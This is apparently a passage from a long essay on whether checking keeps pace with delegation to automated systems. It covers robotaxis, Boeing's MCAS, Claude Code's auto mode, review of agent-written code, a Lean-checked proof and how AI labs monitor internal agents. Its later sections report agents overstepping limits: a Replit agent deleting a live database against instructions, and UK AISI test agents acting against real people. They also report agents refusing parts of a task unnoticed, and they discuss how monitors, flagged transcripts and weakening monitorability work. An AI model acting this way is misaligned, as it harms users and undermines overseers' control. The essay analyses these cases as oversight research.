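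Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system for customers' cars, despite its name. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year before, and argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla. City streets, where driving is harder, also made up more of the miles than before (42%, up from 36%), so the software may not have got worse. Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because NHTSA redacts parts of many of the crash reports it publishes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in these records in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly engaged, but the redactions limit what the public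 can learn about them.

### Waymo took longer

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded. It tested its cars with people at the wheel, then carried selected passengers without a driver, and opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. It then added San Francisco and other cities one at a time. In 2023 it competed with Cruise on the same streets. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) describes Waymo as the cautious one. A Waymo car had as much autonomy as a Cruise car, so the companies differed mostly in how quickly they added cars and cities.

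Waymo also opened its Phoenix service without waiting for proof. At the time, it published data on 6.1 million miles driven with a person at the wheel and only 65,000 without. The data included 18 actual collisions and 29 simulated ones, in which a person had taken over and Waymo estimated what the car would have done otherwise. Counting the errors that a human caught gets more information out of each mile, but 6 million miles are still a small fraction of the 240 million needed to compare deaths.

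Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, later provided much stronger evidence from 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared Waymo's crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, weighted the human figures towards the streets where Waymo's cars drive most, and adjusted for unreported injuries. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. The company puts its crash data online, so outsiders can redo the calculations. But at the human rate, one would expect fewer than one death over that distance, so there are too few miles to conclude much about deaths.

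Even Waymo has missed errors that were easy to look for. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars because they could run into gates and chains. In December it recalled about 3,000 that might drive past a school bus stopped to let children on or off. School buses are common, and a company can test for this error with a hired bus on a test track. The school district in Austin had reported some twenty cases, several of them after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The same month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began investigating that accident.

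Waymo was expanding much faster by then, and Tesla had started its own service in Austin. Competition might have hurried Waymo, but no documents show that it did. When Cruise was racing it in 2023, Waymo apparently felt able to go slower. It could afford to because its parent company, Alphabet, had been covering its losses for years.

### Can four companies show that safety pays?

If luck alone decided which of four companies did best, the safest would still do best one time in four. Narayanan and Kapoor treat Tesla's case as undecided, which leaves three companies and raises the chance to one in three. Their judgement of who was careful may also depend on what happened afterwards, because journalists look hardest at a company's safety culture after it has killed somebody.

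Most robotaxi companies may fail whatever they do. Ford pulled out of Argo AI, another Cruise rival, in late 2022 (Fortune, 2023), though no comparable accident had come first. Suppose safety makes no difference and each company has an 80% chance of failing. Then two careless companies will both fail 64% of the time, so their failure is weak evidence that carelessness ruined them. Waymo's success could also be the cause of its care rather than the result, because a company with a head start and a rich parent can take its time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, the team with a big lead takes the most care.

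The history of Cruise is better evidence than the correlation. With the same cars and the same owner, Cruise was expanding in September 2023 and had no driverless cars on the road by the end of November. The accident and the way Cruise handled it almost certainly caused this. But California's regulator took the cars off the road before passengers could show whether they would stay away. Uber also lost official permission to test in Arizona. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the threat of losing a licence is a check on these companies, but call the role of regulation "small but helpful". Regulation seems to have been decisive for Cruise, which might have carried on in a market without permits.

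Tesla's market value doesn't disprove the claim that careless robotaxi companies end up losing. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, about a tenth of Tesla's value, but Tesla's share price also reflects the cars it sells and hopes about robots. Investors can also be wrong about the future. They valued Cruise at around $30 billion in early 2021, before it had carried any paying passengers. Tesla's value does show that a company can sell driver assistance with weak checks for years and prosper.

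The difference may be due to who bears the loss. A company that runs robotaxis faces the regulator alone when one of them injures someone, whereas a Tesla driver using Autopilot is supposed to be watching the road and can share the blame for a crash. The Miami jury assigned the driver two thirds of it. If this explanation is right, Tesla's incentives will change as it moves to cars without drivers.

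### Boeing and the second sensor

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aviation regulators have held AI to the existing safety standards instead of lowering them. The Boeing 737 MAX had no AI in the modern sense, but it shows how those standards can fail for automation. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS operated while the pilots were flying by hand, without needing their approval. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

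A program that compares two sensors can switch itself off when they disagree. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If MCAS relies on one sensor, it will get a false reading that often. If it compares two, it will act on a false reading only when both fail in the same way on the same flight, which would happen about once in 10 billion flights if the failures were independent. The planes already had a second sensor, and after the accidents Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two.

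The transport committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation of Boeing, including many internal company documents, in September 2020. In December 2010, Airbus had launched the A320neo, a more economical version of its competitor to the 737. The next summer American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and decided to update the 737 instead. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics.

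Boeing had another reason to keep quiet about MCAS. Airlines wanted a jet that their existing pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed not presenting MCAS as a new function, because that might lead to more training. People at Boeing had seen the danger and knew about the missing check. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a false activation and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

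These documents are the best evidence in any of the transport cases that a rival's product led a firm to check less, because they date from before the accidents. They link competition with Airbus to Boeing's schedule, budget and wish to avoid pilot training, but they do not prove that anyone chose a single sensor because of Airbus. Boeing's KC-46, a military tanker, has a version of MCAS that compares two sensors, and Boeing had also competed with Airbus's parent company for that contract. Rivalry alone therefore can't explain why the tanker's system compared sensors and the 737 MAX's did not. However, the air force was not asking Boeing to spare its pilots a few hours of simulator training.

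The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which should have caught the fault, had also delegated more than it could verify. It lets manufacturers' own employees approve much of the work on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to do it all. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people at Boeing who took part in this arrangement. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided on training.

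The accidents cost Boeing about $20 billion, and U.S. airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. Yet in June 2019, three months after the second crash, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of the planes. An airline that preferred a more careful manufacturer could turn only to Airbus for jets of this size, and Airbus already had years of orders to fill.

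## Can machines check the work of AI agents?

A firm that uses AI agents can easily have too few people to check their work, as the FAA did at Boeing. If only people can check what agents do, the verification gap grows with every task the firm hands over. But software can check software too, and it doesn't get tired. Catalini and colleagues' measurability gap keeps widening only if checking stays slow and expensive. So the gap's growth depends on whether human attention limits verification capacity or that capacity can grow along with the machines.

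### People stop reading what they approve

When Claude Code repeatedly prompts users for permission to run commands or change files, they can stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since users may reject a plan just because they want something else done, but people evidently do read plans. A plan concerns what the agent should achieve, whereas permission prompts can come by the dozen in the middle of other work.

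Many users no longer approve every command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval prompts switched off.

To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, judges each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

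Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

A firm that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than with auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to fail on the same cases. Six is a small number, but the table gives little support for relying on a tired person to catch what a machine misses. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

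Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing at risk, and an engineer guarding a company's live database would presumably check more carefully. Each tester faced only one planted command, which was clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about subtler mistakes. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have stopped in the study. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten has included a refusal.

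Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

Outside testers have found some misses too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode, and the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each and had no success in 720 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, and if they tend to go the same way, the bound is closer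 to 3/72, or 4%.

If the 89% holds in ordinary use, auto mode lets through 11% of dangerous commands, about an eighth of the 86% that people let through. A firm that responds by having its agents run eight times as many commands will let through about as many dangerous ones as before. Whether machine checking closes the verification gap therefore depends partly on what the firm does with the time it saves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

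### Who reviews the code that agents write

An agent can obey every permission rule and still write bad code. In most software projects, somebody reviews a pull request before merging it into the product, and the code-sharing site GitHub keeps a public record of who reviewed it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. That figure is misleading because some projects review hardly anything. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests had no review, compared with 35% of the people's. In both groups, more than half of the reviewed requests were reviewed only by AI tools. Based on the paper's figures, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's.

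About a quarter of human comments on the agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of those on requests by people. A firm that counts comments as evidence of human oversight would be counting some of these instructions.

Projects also seem to have become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human requests, about 14%. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, except that the projects delegated first and increased their checking later.

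However, the person who reviewed an agent's code was often the person who had asked the agent to write it. In 40% of the agents' requests, nobody else examined the code, whereas 21.5% of human requests had no independent reviewer. It is hard to say whether that person is a reviewer or an author. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if Agarwal and colleagues count that person as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't.

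*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents contrary evidence from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

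Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. But agents improved during 2025, and if their code was getting better, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The two studies are compatible, since a project can review more of its agents' requests while each reviewer looks less closely. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests the queue was growing.

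Other evidence suggests that review is under strain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure that authors spend about an hour actively working on the average change between sending it for review and submitting it. At that rate, an agent that opens twenty pull requests a day would create about twenty hours of work a day for someone.

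Most data from inside companies come from vendors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. In 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. Bugs rose by only 9%, perhaps because reviewers kept up or because the worst bugs had not been found yet.

Bugs in agents' code are a better test of whether the missing review did any harm. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted how often projects reversed a change within 90 days of merging it:

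| Author of the change | Reversed within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Agents' changes were also less likely than people's to contain patterns that often indicate a security flaw (2.9% compared with 4.6%). People may give agents easier, better-defined tasks, so these results do not prove that agents program as well as people. But they are evidence against the idea that unchecked agent code was already causing widespread damage.

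Some faults take longer than 90 days to matter. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how closely each new function in one large project resembled a function the project already had. By that measure, agents' code was 1.87 times as redundant as people's. Somebody may later fix a bug in one copy and miss the other. But reviewers across a wider set of projects reacted less negatively to agents' code than to people's, perhaps because the agents' code looked tidy and worked.

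AI reviewers could in principle take over this work, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far better than those in any of these studies, which mostly use data from 2025. The older tools did poorly in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which looked at 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those that only an AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Projects may have left their least important requests to the AI, which would explain some of the difference. Twelve of the 13 AI reviewers also produced many comments that nobody could act on.

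### A proof that nobody has read

Machines can check mathematical proofs that are too long for a person to practically read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. Alpöge had considered a written version, but Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that such versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

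The developers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They could do so because it was a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called the kernel tests whether the rules allow each step, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it or how clever the idea behind it was.

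The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts confirmed that the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers and got the same result.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and not a similar one.
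4. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Only the first check required people to understand any mathematics, and it concerned a short statement that they had examined long before; computers did the other checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A few days later, Alpöge posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which also passed.

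Butler and Finelli's warning that separately written programs may share faults applies to proof checkers too, and Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof. But two of the checkers have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. No firm has that kind of assurance about a second AI model that checks the first one's work.

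Even here, a person has to make sure that the computer is checking the right thing. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), what readers should test before they believe such a claim about AI-written code. His examples came from 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one case it proved an impressive corollary rather than the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could have assumed that it did.

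Certification does not produce understanding either. Rubinstein's draft guide to the Riemann proof is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove. Mathematicians can tolerate not understanding a proof for a while, but a bank that refuses a loan has to give the applicant a reason, and an engineer who doesn't understand a program will struggle to repair it.

### Why most business tasks lack such a checker

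Nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a customer to deserve a refund. That depends on whether the parcel arrived broken, which is a fact about the world and not about the shop's records. It also depends on judgement, such as whether to make an exception for a loyal customer who missed the deadline by a day.

The shop could still state some narrower rules exactly. For example, its program should never refund more than the customer paid, or refund the same order twice. A computer might be able to prove that the program always obeys both rules, but a program that refused every request would obey them too.

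Some companies already use proofs for tasks of this narrower kind. Amazon's cloud business has a language called Cedar, in which customers write rules about who may open or change what. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon proves security properties of a model of Cedar in Lean, then tests whether the working software behaves like the model. This is possible because there is an exact answer to whether the rules let a given user open a given file, but the proofs don't cover whether the customer wrote sensible rules.

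| Task | What a machine can settle | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows from the last | Whether the theorem is the one they wanted |
| Access rules | Whether the rules allow a given action | Whether the rules suit the business |
| Software | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Refunds | Whether the amount and date match the records | Whether the customer is telling the truth |

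Checking relies more on human judgement for tasks further down the table. Narayanan expects people to keep doing such tasks, but firms can delegate a task before it is fully specified, as the shop could do now with refunds.

### When the checker is another agent

When a task has no exact answer, the checker is usually another AI model, which produces a judgment rather than a proof. The usefulness of that judgment depends on how much the checker can see. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, calls this monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

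AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor. UK AISI, which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening. For example, models used to write out their reasoning on hard problems, so a monitor could read it, but they now solve more of these problems without writing it out. The institute had predicted in May that these properties would weaken, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than it had expected.

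This matters most when a firm worries that an agent might hide something, and less for ordinary mistakes, which the shop's accountant can find in the payment records without knowing how the program made them. Still, it means that better models do not automatically improve oversight, because the system being checked can become harder to read even as the checker improves.

A firm might hope to solve the problem by having several agents check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

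Each treated patient adds $3,500 to the total, so the budget covers 14 treatments, but 28 of the patients had sepsis. A program that stayed within the budget would therefore miss at least half of the cases. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see whether the agents would exceed the budget or miss cases, and the teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With two older models the gap was about 35 points, and with two others it was 5 or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm could not have predicted either result from how capable the model was.

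Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to treat the problem as another agent's job. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing problems accounted for about 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap less well for the news recommender.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told them to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. This resembles Rosenbacke and colleagues' advice to name a person who can say no. The study covers only Claude models, and it forced the agents into a trade-off that many real tasks do not involve. Still, it gives firms good reason not to count every extra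 agent as an extra check.

So verification capacity can grow with the machines, but unevenly. It grows almost without limit where a task can be stated exactly and checked reliably, and substantially where the danger is easy to recognise, as with the planted commands. It grows least where the checker has to judge the quality of the work.

### How much of the gap comes from rivals

Approval fatigue can occur without competition. Anthropic's testers stopped looking closely even though they had no rivals, and so did reviewers on GitHub, many of whom work on free software that nobody sells.

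Competition could still lead a firm to accept this. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worthwhile, because AI tools catch a growing share of faults while people review no faster than before. It also argues that fast delivery is a competitive advantage, which makes waiting for a reviewer "an increasingly unacceptable tax". A manager who accepted this argument would drop human review partly because of rivals. If the AI tools are good enough, that decision would be sensible and create no verification gap.

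Surveys do not settle whether machines can check the work of AI agents. The *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, found that 78% of the 950 senior business leaders surveyed were not strongly confident of passing an outside audit of their AI governance within three months. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) reports that 81% of technology firms were expanding or had fully integrated AI agents, compared with 38% across all industries, and describes adoption as running ahead of controls.

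These figures are weak evidence about verification. An executive's confidence about an audit may depend more on paperwork than on whether anyone catches the agents' errors. Grant Thornton also sells advice on such matters, so it benefits if executives feel unprepared. The figures don't compare firms with many rivals to firms with few. Grant Thornton's *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters* attributes poor AI performance to disagreement among a firm's own executives.

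Among firms that had fully integrated AI, 74% were strongly confident of passing, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Perhaps these firms put controls in place before they delegated more, as the verification view predicts. But the firms that delegate most may just be the most optimistic, and their confidence in their controls could be misplaced, as it was for Knight Capital's managers.

In July 2025 an agent from the American company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Software companies have long known how to keep test data apart from live data, and doing so is fairly cheap. Replit was competing with many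 other coding tools and may have skipped the precaution in a hurry, but an oversight would explain the omission just as well.

Amazon had a similar experience with its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers let Kiro make changes that caused a 13-hour interruption to a service for tracking cloud costs. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access rights, not the AI. Like the firm in the previous case, it added a check after the accident, requiring a second person to review access to live systems. If Amazon is right about the cause, the agent had more authority than anyone intended, which is hard to describe as a deliberate attempt to beat a rival.

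UK AISI had a similar problem, although it has no customers to lose. During one of its cybersecurity tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its work around the start of October. Its agents, too, were free to do more than anyone was checking, so commercial rivalry cannot be the only cause. But the institute could stop for weeks without losing business to a competitor, and a company that sells agents may not feel able to.

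## How far AI laboratories delegate their own research

The companies that build the leading AI models have more to lose from a pause than a government institute does, because their rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. They also know better than most firms how agents fail, and they now use agents to build their next models. If fear of unchecked errors can stop any firm from delegating more than it can verify, it should stop these companies.

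### What Anthropic and OpenAI have handed over

In early 2025 Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and by September more than 90%. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

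Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck because Claude wrote code faster than engineers could review it. That partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since review can slow a company down only if code is held until it has been reviewed. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the extra check is useful, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

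An agent can write all the code for a project without helping to decide the project's purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore estimates how much of the work AI directs, on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result.

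In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic will publish such figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. It then used Claude to make the measurement. One copy studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how much of it AI had done.

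OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Running time is a poor measure of how much work OpenAI has delegated, because an agent that runs for eight hours may achieve very little. People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI adds that people set its research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

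A laboratory that refused to delegate would probably fall behind quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the models' abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

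### Why each human step gets harder to keep

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide this delegation into three parts: the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions such as which experiments to run or whether to release a model. They think the leading companies have almost finished handing over the work, are quickly handing over review, and have handed over decisions the least.

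They expect competition to push companies to hand over the rest, and they use Amdahl's law to explain why. This law from computing describes how the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If a share p of the process becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, with 60 spent on the work, 30 on review and 10 on decisions. Suppose also that agents can do each part ten times as fast.

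| Days per project | People do everything | Agents do the work | Agents also review | Agents also decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 60 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Review** | 30 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| **Decisions** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | 100 | 46 | 19 | 10 |
| **Projects per year** | 3.7 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 36.5 |

If the company had automated review first, while people still did the work, each project would have taken 73 days, and the company would have finished 5 projects a year instead of 3.7. Once agents do the work, automating review raises the number from 7.9 to 19.2. Human review therefore reduces output by about one project a year at first and eleven later, even though the reviewers work as fast as before. The effect seems to be large in practice, since Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people.

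Review also prevents mistakes, which the table does not count. Suppose that without human review some projects fail and the company has to repeat them. At 19 days per attempt, it would still finish more projects than at 46 days with review, unless more than about 59% of attempts failed. But this calculation counts a failure only as lost time. Pistillo and colleagues worry about agents with goals that their developers did not intend. Such an agent could tamper with the training of the next model or with the tests meant to detect the problem, and that model could then do the same to its successor. Much of the harm might fall on the public, so it would be an external loss.

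Amdahl's law also applies to a monopoly, which would still like to finish 19 projects a year instead of eight. Competition adds the fear that whoever finishes them first will stay ahead for good. The report quotes Anthropic as expecting that an early advantage could turn into a lasting lead.

The report's evidence about the delegation of decisions is weaker than its conclusion. Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions about release. But at level 4 people still approve the results, and according to the sources they cite, senior staff still make the most consequential decisions. Their better argument is that approval can become a formality. In a trial they cite, people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret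 without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

### Fifty transcripts a week

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. It uses two kinds of automatic monitor to watch them. One checks each action before the agent takes it. According to IT之家, this monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. The other reads transcripts, the records of what an agent has done, and flags about 100,000 a week. Other software then filters and summarises these, and about 50 a week reach a person.

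Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues calculate it from the company's statement that the monitor flags one or two in every thousand. At those rates, 100,000 flags a week imply between 50 million and 100 million transcripts. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that it sends between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions for review.

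People could not read every transcript. If each took ten minutes, reading 50 million a week would require more than 200,000 full-time reviewers. Reading only the flagged transcripts would require about 420, which is expensive but conceivable for a company of Anthropic's size. The 50 that people now read would take one reviewer about a day, and ten times as many would take two full-time reviewers. Real transcripts may take much longer than ten minutes, but Anthropic could clearly afford to read more than it does.

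The value of this review depends on how well the software picks the 50 transcripts. It picks those it ranks as most urgent, so they are far more likely to contain misconduct than 50 chosen at random. For the same reason, reviewers can't use them to estimate how much misconduct there is in the other 99,950 flagged transcripts, or in the millions that the monitor never flagged. The company said in its August risk report that it had not extensively tested the summarising and human review steps.

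Pistillo and colleagues propose a useful test in which a company would plant known faults in its agents' activity, such as a code change that secretly opens a back door, and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Airports test screeners in the same way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo has already run similar tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors, so Apollo may benefit if governments require more of them. But nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Planting a few dozen faults would cost very little compared with training a model, so it is hard to blame competition for the lack of such a test.

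A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 a week, they would need almost two years to review 5,000 urgent cases. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but they would have to work quickly because the agents could carry on in the meantime.

A reviewer who reads a transcript for misconduct may see that an agent tried to switch off a monitor, but not that it drew the wrong conclusion from an experiment. But the count of 50 transcripts leaves out the checking done by engineers who read Claude's code and researchers who examine its results, so it does not follow that people check only one in a million pieces of work. The companies publish little about how thoroughly they check quality, which one would need to know to measure their verification gap.

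In some cases, agents at AI companies have been able to do more than anyone was effectively checking. Webull reported that in one case Anthropic disclosed, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a person reviewed the work three days later. During 2026, agents at all the leading AI companies also acted outside the limits the companies had intended, sometimes harming outsiders.

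### What the companies say about their rivals

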